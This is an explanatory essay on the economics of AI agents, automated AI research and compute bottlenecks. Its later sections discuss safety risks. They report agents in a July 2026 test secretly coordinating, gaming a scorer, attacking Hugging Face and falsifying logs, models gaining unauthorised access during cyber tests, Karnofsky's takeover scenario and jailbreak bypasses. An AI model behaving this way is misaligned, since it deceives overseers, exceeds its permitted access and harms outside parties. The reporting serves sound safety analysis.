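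Even if wages rise, labour's share of income falls towards zero, because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo uses estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers, which would give eight billion brains 80,000 to 8 million times the computers' power. If the computers' power grew 2.6-fold a year, as AI computing power did in Li's one-year estimate, it would match that of the brains in 12 to 17 years. This projection extends one year's growth over more than a decade, and matching a worker may take much more or less computing power than a brain uses.

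Jones and Tonetti get the opposite result when they assume that 3% of tasks will always need people. Machines then become so plentiful that capital's share of income falls to zero and workers receive almost everything. The two results differ because Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every essential task. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe his results as predictions about a world with both artificial general intelligence and abundant computing resources, so they are not forecasts of the next few years.

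Restrepo's account of the transition is more useful for those years. If AI can already do a task but compute is scarce, companies automate it gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but AI cannot yet do the task, companies automate it as soon as a breakthrough makes that possible, and wages can drop suddenly. The office work in Epoch AI's tests looks more like the second case, since the models failed even though attempts were affordable. Coding looks more like the first case, since customers have run into usage limits.

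### A boom or a glut

Hundreds of millions of agents would raise output only if someone had work for them. Li and Bye calculated that the chips behind their agent count would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices if 20% of the computing power served paying customers. But if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

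If that $1 trillion is what customers would spend at current prices, companies will have to cut prices to keep their chips busy. The effect on revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls 1%. If ε is constant and capacity is k times what customers would buy at today's price,

price needed to sell everything = today's price × k^(−1/ε)

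Take a capacity worth $4 trillion at current prices, so that k is 4:

| Price elasticity of demand | Price, as a share of today's | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | $0.25 trillion |
| 1 | 25% | $1 trillion |
| 2 | 50% | $2 trillion |
| 4 | 71% | $2.8 trillion |

If the elasticity is below 1, selling the extra capacity reduces revenue. That would be a disastrous glut for investors, but customers would get four times as much AI work while paying a quarter as much in total. Revenue rises with capacity when the elasticity is above 1, but even at an elasticity of 4 it stays well short of $4 trillion.

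Duane McMullen, a reader of Li and Bye's article, said that relying on current token prices is a big assumption because they have been falling so quickly. But falling prices do not by themselves show a glut. If better software lets a chip produce twice as many tokens and each sells for half as much, revenue per chip stays the same.

Economists don't yet have a good estimate of the elasticity. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that it is above 1, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile, but does not measure it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates one part of it, the effect of price on the number of tokens used per request. In two versions of the analysis, a 1% price cut raised tokens per request by about 0.1%, and in another it lowered them by 0.2%.

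Tokens per request from coding agents nearly tripled between March and October 2026, from 41,000 to 118,000, while quality-adjusted prices fell. Part of the increase may have come from agents taking on longer jobs. That would be an effect of capability, which lets companies sell more at the same price.

An elasticity above 1 is compatible with the weak-links argument, in which a task takes a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper, because the two can apply at different times. AI's share of spending can rise while lower prices and better models let AI take on new tasks. Once AI does every task it can, further price cuts shrink that share, much as computers' share of business income fell after 2000. A glut is therefore most likely if developers add chips faster than models learn new tasks and companies find uses for them.

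Today's chip shortage could become a glut in a few years. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicted in May that chips would remain scarce for 12 to 18 months and that token use would rise 24-fold by 2030. That rise works out to about 2.2-fold a year over four years, but Li found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in one year. If both rates held, capacity would soon overtake demand. If token use instead kept growing tenfold a year, as Epoch AI found for recent traffic, the shortage would get worse.

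### What the data can show so far

A small effect of AI could easily go unnoticed in productivity statistics. A gain of 1.5% spread over ten years would add only 0.15 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation. A very large effect would be hard to miss, such as growth of more than 6% a year, which Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario reaches by 2030.

Labour's share of income is also hard to interpret. Restrepo predicts that it will fall as AI takes over work, but it was already falling before AI agents were widely used. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. A further fall in labour's share would therefore not by itself show that AI was replacing workers. High profits at chip sellers would also lower labour's share, even if AI had not replaced anyone.

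Call centres should be one of the first places to lose jobs to AI, because chatbots can already answer many routine questions cheaply. But if one country loses call-centre jobs, the cause may be employers moving the work to a cheaper country rather than AI. Lower costs may also lead companies to offer more customer service, which would offset some of the losses.

Broader employment data do not show an effect either way. Esposito and Zhang compared job gains and losses in American industries that are more and less exposed to language models, using data up to the first quarter of 2026. They found that neither gains nor losses were related to exposure. Their model predicts this result if companies adopt AI slowly, but so would a model in which AI has no effect on jobs.

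Esposito and Zhang also explain why payroll statistics may show job losses from AI before job gains. Job cuts at existing companies appear in the figures promptly, but a new company appears only once it hires someone, and its founder may work alone for months or years first. They cite studies finding that business formation has risen 10% to 20% in industries where AI can help with the work of starting a company. During the computing era, firms founded in 1978 or later provided 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998, while total employment at older firms fell.

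In these simulations, the speed of adoption has a large effect on paid working hours. If every company gained the benefits of AI at once, hours would immediately fall by 4.6%. If the same gains spread over seven years, hours would fall by only about 0.25% and recover after about seven years. The recovery depends on new products and growing companies needing staff, and a start-up that runs mostly on AI agents may hire fewer people than one founded in the 1980s did.

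## When AI does AI research

Few people work in AI research, but automating it could change every other quantity in a forecast because it produces better AI. An AI system that finds a better training method makes the next model more capable, and one that finds a way to run models with less compute lets more of them work on the same chips. Either way, more AI labour is available for the next round of research. Chan and colleagues call this feedback an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

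### A model of the feedback

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, adapt an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

improvement in software per year = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is software quality, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour. F combines K and L into a single research input, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponents λ and φ allow for diminishing returns. If λ is below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles the year's progress, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, a constant research input yields a smaller percentage improvement each year, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

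The feedback enters through labour, which includes both people and AI:

L = H + A × K_run / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_run is the compute for running AI researchers, and c is the compute each AI researcher needed with the original software. If better software doubles A, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

If AI can do all the research and compute for experiments never runs short, the outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ / (1 − φ). Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant rate if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and 1 − φ was 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76%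 as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress ends up more than ten times as fast as at the start. Without the feedback, nine doublings would take about 40 months.

The 17-month estimate is uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval for r extends below 1. The timing also depends on λ and φ separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the research input more than doubles progress, which is hard to reconcile with duplicated work. If λ and 1 − φ were both half as large, r would be unchanged, but a tenfold acceleration would take 17 doublings and about 32 months.

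The historical record may also count as software progress some gains that growing compute made possible. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a model design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Researchers with fixed compute would not get the extra benefit. He expects the distortion to be small because he thinks companies measure their algorithms' progress every few months, which is too short a time for compute to grow much.

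### Where number, speed and ability enter

In the equation, a thousand AI researchers are the same amount of labour as one who works a thousand times as fast. In practice, speed helps more than numbers where each idea depends on the last, as Amdahl's law implies. With λ at 0.5, ten times as many researchers make only 3.2 times as much progress. But researchers who think faster still have to wait for a three-month training run to finish.

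The equation may overstate even the effect of adding more AI workers. It implies that every doubling of the AI workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Mantell and Stewart report that Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining research could delay or prevent runaway growth.

An AI's capability determines which research tasks it can do. In Tadepalli's model the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If AI can do half of them and people concentrate on the other half, unlimited AI labour multiplies research output by at most six. If AI can do three-quarters, the limit is about 35. A more capable model raises this limit but supplies no extra labour, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both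 capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency, both of which must exceed 1. His main estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so on his evidence the cost of running AI researchers is more likely to limit the feedback than their ability is.

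That ranking depends on METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work give reason to doubt the assumption, because the models failed at short tasks that required judgement. If much of AI research consists of such tasks, capability is growing more slowly than he estimates.

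### A thousand times the labour

Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, which is the subject of the main dispute about the feedback. Suppose that automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the chips available for experiments stay the same. If labour and compute have equal weights, and each is measured relative to its present amount, the research input follows the same formula as the surveying firm's output:

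F = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between experimental compute and labour. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of K × L (the Cobb–Douglas case), and the research input rises by a factor of the square root of 1,000, or about 32. When σ is 0.5, the research input rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.0005), just under twice its present level, and it cannot exceed twice that level however much labour is added.

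| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times today's research input | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

If the elasticity is low, the laboratory soon has far more good ideas than it has the chips to test. If it is high, researchers can make do with fewer chips by designing each experiment more carefully, trying ideas on small models first and catching mistakes before a run starts.

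The limit of two also depends on weighting compute and labour equally. If compute had a weight of 0.1 and labour 0.9, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 would be ten. A compute bottleneck would not stop progress, because compute is growing. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that spending on compute was rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited AI labour, research would double once and then grow only as fast as the supply of chips for experiments.

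### Why the estimates of the elasticity conflict

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute:

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

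They estimated σ at 2.58. On that estimate, if wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use six times as much compute per employee.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that an experiment must be nearly as large as a frontier training run to be informative. Under that assumption, the useful input is the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier run, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

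Both answers come from the same history. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought so much more of it that staff fell as a share of costs, as happens when compute can stand in for people. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as they became more expensive, so they probably can't do without them.

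Neither estimate is good enough to settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they did not observe research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes, also from media reports, that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments, which suggests a much higher ratio. The estimates depend on changes over time, so a constant error in the ratio would not matter, but a ratio that rose or fell would distort both. The distortion would be largest in the near-frontier version, because a fixed ratio means the number of experiments never changed.

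The first version has problems too. Accounting for the size of training runs removed the whole effect, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity in the first version fell from above 1 to 0.89.

It would help to know how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Researchers already extrapolate from small training runs, but some methods that improve small models have no effect on large ones or make them worse. Whitfill and Wu treat skill at extrapolation as fixed, but an AI that was much better at it than people would get more useful experiments out of the same chips.

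### The slow company

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* approaches the dispute through three imaginary companies. The first resembles a large AI laboratory. The second has fewer staff and much less time. The third has AI researchers who are as good as the world's hundred best human researchers and think 50 times as fast. All three have the same total compute, measured in years of work by H100s, an older Nvidia chip.

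| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Most people expect the slow company to achieve much less than the normal one, even with so many chips. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects this should also expect the automated company to achieve much more than the normal one. Chan and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument, in which progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

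The standard formula doesn't support this reversal. Multiplying researchers by working time gives the slow company about 1/260 of the normal company's labour and the automated company 2,500 times as much. Leaving aside the quality of the researchers, and with equal weights, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Slow company's research input | Automated company's research input |
|---|---|---|
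| 0.5 | 0.8% of normal | 2 times normal |
| 1 | 6% | 50 times |
| 2.58 | 34% | 820 times |

If labour and compute are both necessary and neither can easily replace the other, a shortage of labour severely slows research, but extra labour soon stops helping. This formula therefore implies that the worse the slow company does, the less the automated one gains. Someone who is sure that the slow company would achieve almost nothing has a reason to expect a bottleneck.

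The argument's defenders reply that the formula puts today's companies exactly at the point where compute replaces labour as the main constraint, which would be a strange coincidence. Companies do balance spending on staff against spending on chips, but they can't hire people who think 50 times as fast at any salary. Research compute has also grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so if the range in which both inputs matter were narrow, the industry should have passed through it long ago.

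The last point holds only if raw compute is the right measure. Training runs have grown as well, so the number of near-frontier experiments may have changed little, and the argument then depends again on Whitfill and Wu's two versions. In the discussion of the post, one participant suggested that automated researchers could avoid the problem by working on smaller models, though they might give up a thousandfold in training compute, which he estimated was equal to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Another doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, because they were too weak to learn to reason.

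Another objection is that the slow company would have no methods for using its 625,000 chips per researcher, because the field developed with far fewer chips per researcher. Part of its failure would come from the sudden change, and that part would not imply a matching gain for the automated company. The thought experiment still leaves sceptics to explain why labour matters so much below today's level and so little above it, but it cannot show whether the gain would be twofold or 800-fold.

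### Two forecasts of the speed-up

MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast technological progress as a whole. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they calculate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than people's. Growth this fast can go unnoticed until late. If AI now did 1% as much research as people and its labour grew 25-fold a year, it would do a quarter as much as people after one year and more than six times as much after two. They conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, with larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

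Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration within about 18 months is narrower, since it covers only AI software and starts from full automation. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development (R&D) work on its own in March 2026 and 26% in August, with only high-level human supervision. Under Tadepalli's formula, automating 26% of the tasks could at most roughly double research output, even with unlimited AI labour. Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's trend and tentatively expect that by the middle of 2028 AI will handle projects that take people months.

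Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could supply 20 million AI researchers. Depending on the elasticity, that workforce could multiply research by hundreds or only double it. Both forecasts therefore assume that experiments will not hold back AI labour much. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast has more room for error, because a tenfold speed-up spread over a decade could still happen despite delays that would make an 18-month schedule impossible.

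### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. The growth has been uneven. As Willison reads OpenAI's chart, the median researcher used almost nothing in February, about $50 a day by April and $150 by June. Use then levelled off before jumping to around $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, use jumped because the model was more capable, which made many more tasks worth giving to agents.

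Such growth cannot last long. After twelve monthly doublings, $600 a day would become about $2.5 million a day, while OpenAI's spending on compute is only tripling each year. Agents would soon have to compete for chips with experiments and paying customers.

The spending measures how much AI labour goes into research, and the resulting progress may grow much more slowly. OpenAI reports that each active experimenter was running more experiments than ever in August, but adds that the company's available compute had also grown. People also still make some of the most important decisions, and high-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the tokens that agents wrote.

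These figures cannot settle the dispute about compute either. OpenAI's research agents worked 3.1 days for each day of human labour. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, a generous assumption, total labour would be 4.1 times human labour. With equal weights and fixed compute, the research input would grow by a factor of 1.6 if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, 2 if it were 1, and 2.3 if it were 2.58. Nobody measures research output precisely enough to tell these apart. The theories' predictions differ clearly only once labour has grown many times more than this.

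### Why pretraining loss began to fall faster

A more direct measure of progress is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

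AI doing research is one possible reason the loss began to fall faster, but the timing counts against it as the initial cause. The change began around February, when OpenAI's median researcher still barely used coding agents. The ideas behind a model also have to exist before its training starts, often months before release. Agents could have contributed more to the models that followed in the summer and autumn.

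The LessWrong user gw offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas people had already developed, and then used compute that it couldn't use well before. gw does not claim to be certain, but the explanation fits the date and suddenness of the change. Pachocki himself expects the burst of AI-assisted advances in training to come later, perhaps as early as 2027, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

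Loss can also fall faster without finished models improving faster. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2026, loss broke its trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index did not. As a possible explanation, METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

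The scores of Anthropic's models began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and many observers credited coding agents. The blogger nostalgebraist, writing in late 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, replies that the pace of OpenAI's scores had already doubled in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have begun large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. This weakens the case that agents caused Anthropic's speedup but doesn't rule it out, since agents had become useful by then.

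METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data when it studied the question, but outsiders cannot check most of its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Two kinds of data would help separate the causes of progress. Losses for models trained with equal compute would show how much of the models' improvement came from better algorithms, and a comparison of research teams with and without agents would show how much of the algorithmic improvement was due to AI.

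## How each dimension changes the safety risks

The formula for successful tasks per day also applies to harmful tasks. A criminal who wants AI to break into computers needs a model that can do it, money for the tokens, and access. Agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for, and the damage then depends largely on how many are running and how fast they act. A safeguard against one of these risks may not reduce another.

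### New abilities

A more capable model can succeed at harmful tasks that weaker models always fail, so most companies' safety policies call for testing what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold before releasing it. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

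Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical level for hacking could invent a new way to attack a well-defended target and carry it out, given only a general goal and no human guidance. OpenAI says that if a model reaches this level, it will "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards and security controls. The commitment is voluntary, although the European Union's AI Act requires developers of frontier models to adopt some policy of this kind.

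Tests that measure only how often a model succeeds can rank a less dangerous model above a more dangerous one. Suppose one model succeeds at an attack 60% of the time and costs $10,000 per attempt, while another succeeds 20% of the time and costs $100. Only the first would exceed a 50% threshold, but a criminal with $100,000 could expect six successes from the first model and 200 from the second.

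### Cheap attacks

Much of the recent concern is about familiar crimes. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research showing that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already face. Johnson's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports growing worry about cheaper, more efficient models.

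Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, measured the cost of one serious kind of attack. In their tests for Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working exploits, which use software flaws to break in, for six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 of computing each. The same model failed against Google's Chrome after spending about $100,000 on computing, so ability still limits what a cheap model can attack.

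The $1,000 leaves out the cost of getting started. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests, or about $17,000 per version. If they went on to attack 100 versions at $1,000 each, the average would fall to about $2,000, so low running costs help repeat attackers most. Their attacks on the latest versions also used the same flaw, which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, has since fixed. The six successes are therefore weaker evidence than six unrelated ones would be.

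As attacks get cheaper, more victims become worth attacking. If half of all attempts succeed, an attack that costs $50,000 is profitable on average only when a success brings in more than $100,000. At $1,000 per attack, the threshold falls to $2,000, which makes many small businesses worth attacking. Attacks on popular software cost even less per victim. If an exploit that took $1,000 of computing reached one in a thousand of Firefox's 200 million users, the computing would cost half a cent per victim.

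Edelman compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5 (*US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*). But *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists 27 attacks involving AI in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI did some of the attack work in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases.

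The two findings are compatible. The database counts what somebody noticed and wrote up, so part of the increase may come from closer attention. A couple of hundred attacks could also leave a national poll unchanged, because ordinary fraud and data theft already affect so many people. The polls are good evidence against a large wave of AI crime reaching American households by September. They provide little evidence about the effect of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released only in August.

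### Danger in numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. It assumes only that AI could do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer. Bostrom and others had imagined a superintelligence that develops advanced weapons or manipulates people with extraordinary skill.

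Karnofsky argues that because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, the hardware that trained the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, which might raise their number into the billions. Karnofsky thinks people should worry about them as they would about an equally large population on another planet that was using the internet to bring down civilisation.

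Karnofsky's numbers no longer look implausibly high. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents, although that counts the world's supply and Karnofsky was describing one developer's. But today's agents still fail at much ordinary office work, so they don't meet his assumption about ability.

The more serious objection is that a hundred million copies working for separate customers have no common plan. To threaten anyone together, they would first have to find one another, agree on a goal and divide the work before people noticed and switched off the servers. Karnofsky deliberately assumed that the systems would coordinate against humanity and left the reasons for later posts.

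He did answer several related objections. He says the copies could avoid a shutdown by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them, or by making a company's computers appear to be doing normal work. He expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success. He also argues that a balance of power between companies or governments would not help if the AI systems on every side cooperated with one another. That last reply assumes the AI systems would coordinate, which is the point in dispute. He makes a strong case that people would struggle to contain a large coordinated group, but he doesn't show that such a group is likely to form.

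Having more agents can make a conspiracy among them harder to hide. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a plan, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one reported it. But copies of one model share weights and may respond alike. In the extreme case, either all of them report the plan or none do, and the chance of a report is only 1%.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's tests in July 2026 provided some evidence about coordination between agents. The company ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing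 AI models.

The trouble began mostly with agents that had accidentally received impossible tasks and looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents shared a short-term goal because they were all taking the same test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted to harm people.

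The agents organised themselves quickly, with more than 50 joining within a few hours of the first message. One agent came to coordinate much of the work, giving hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to that coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

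Coordination is therefore a weaker barrier than Karnofsky's critics might hope. But cooperating on a shared test for a few days is much easier than maintaining a secret plan across several companies. At most a few per cent of the agents took part, and their activity declined as their runs ended. At least one agent did not join in after describing the attack as malicious in its reasoning, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

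The number of agents probably mattered from the start. Suppose that each agent had a one-in-10,000 chance of opening a channel that others could find. A group of 100 would have only a 1% chance of producing such a channel, but a group of 30,000 would have a 95% chance. A safety test with 100 agents would almost certainly miss behaviour that a full-scale run would very likely show.

METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. One reader on LessWrong criticised OpenAI's terms and called for the access and independence that American transport-accident investigators have. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had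 successfully falsified records, all on a small scale, so an investigator cannot assume that an agent's own log is accurate.

### Rare failures among many copies

Agents can also do harm without coordinating. Suppose that an agent does something seriously harmful once in every million agent-days. One agent would run for more than 2,700 years, on average, before failing. With 50 million agents running,

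50,000,000 agents × 1 failure per 1,000,000 agent-days = 50 failures a day

More agents mean more failures unless each agent becomes safer. Epoch AI found that capacity for agent work was growing 4.6-fold a year. If the number of agents grew that fast, developers would have to cut each agent's failure rate 4.6-fold a year to keep failures at 50 a day.

If failures are independent, a developer needs to test for about 3 million agent-days without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million per agent-day. But copies of a model share weaknesses, so an unusual web page or a software update could cause many of them to make the same mistake at once.

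The next table compares 50 million agents that fail independently with 50 million that fail only when a common trigger appears. The trigger appears on one day in 1,000 and makes 0.1% of the agents fail.

| | Independent failures | Common trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 50 | 50 |
| Typical day | 36 to 64 | 0 |
| Worst day in 1,000 | About 74 | 50,000 |

A team that can investigate 100 failures a day would keep up in the first case. In the second, it would have no failures to investigate for years and then a 500-day backlog. A developer who tested 3 million agents on a single day would have a one-in-1,000 chance of seeing the trigger.

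Real failures have clustered too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

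Anthropic found three of the four serious cases among about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four and no others, or one in 120 million. The first rate is about 2,500 times the second, so the average risk over all of a model's work can be far lower than the risk in one setting. The later search could also have missed cases, since the first search overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

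Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that in October, agents in another company's safety test probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also happened during tests. Testers often give models hacking tasks or put them in other situations that invite bad behaviour, and they read the transcripts more closely than most customers do. Failures may therefore be rarer in ordinary use, or people may notice fewer of them.

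### Faster than people can respond

A fast agent can do more damage before anyone stops it. If every agent acts at a steady pace,

actions before the stop = agents × actions per second × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a developer can stop all its agents within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If 10,000 agents each take an action every five seconds, they take 70,000 actions in that time. If staff first need an hour to notice the problem and give the order, the agents take another 7.2 million. Making the halt system ten times as fast would reduce the total by less than 1%, while cutting that hour to six minutes would reduce it by almost 90%.

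In July, nearly three days passed between the first message and the afternoon when about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face. Even an instant halt could have helped only after someone ordered it, and people could not easily have followed the conversation. Reading 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, or 24 working days. Developers need automatic monitors to keep up, but a monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots.

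Halt systems also have a limited reach. They can stop a model on the developer's own hardware, but not a program that an agent has already installed elsewhere, and not an open-weight model on someone else's computers. Defenders outside the laboratory depend on how fast they can repair their software:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 builds its fastest Firefox exploit | 12 hours |
| The July agents go from a first message to a mass attack | Under 3 days |
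| Firefox and Chrome ship their next regular update | Up to 1 week |

Ament and colleagues warn that weekly updates may be too slow, since real attackers could work faster than their experiment did. They recommend that developers keep each fix private until it is ready to reach users, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is.

### Releasing the weights

A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and that by 12 June the American government had ordered it shut down for all users worldwide. No government could have shut down a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

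Safeguards built into an open-weight model offer little protection against a determined user. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so readers have reason to want an independent test. Whatever such a test finds, CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards, however well those resist clever prompts.

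Hosted models are also vulnerable. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many topics, in models from xAI and Google. But developers of hosted models can fix a weakness for every user at once.

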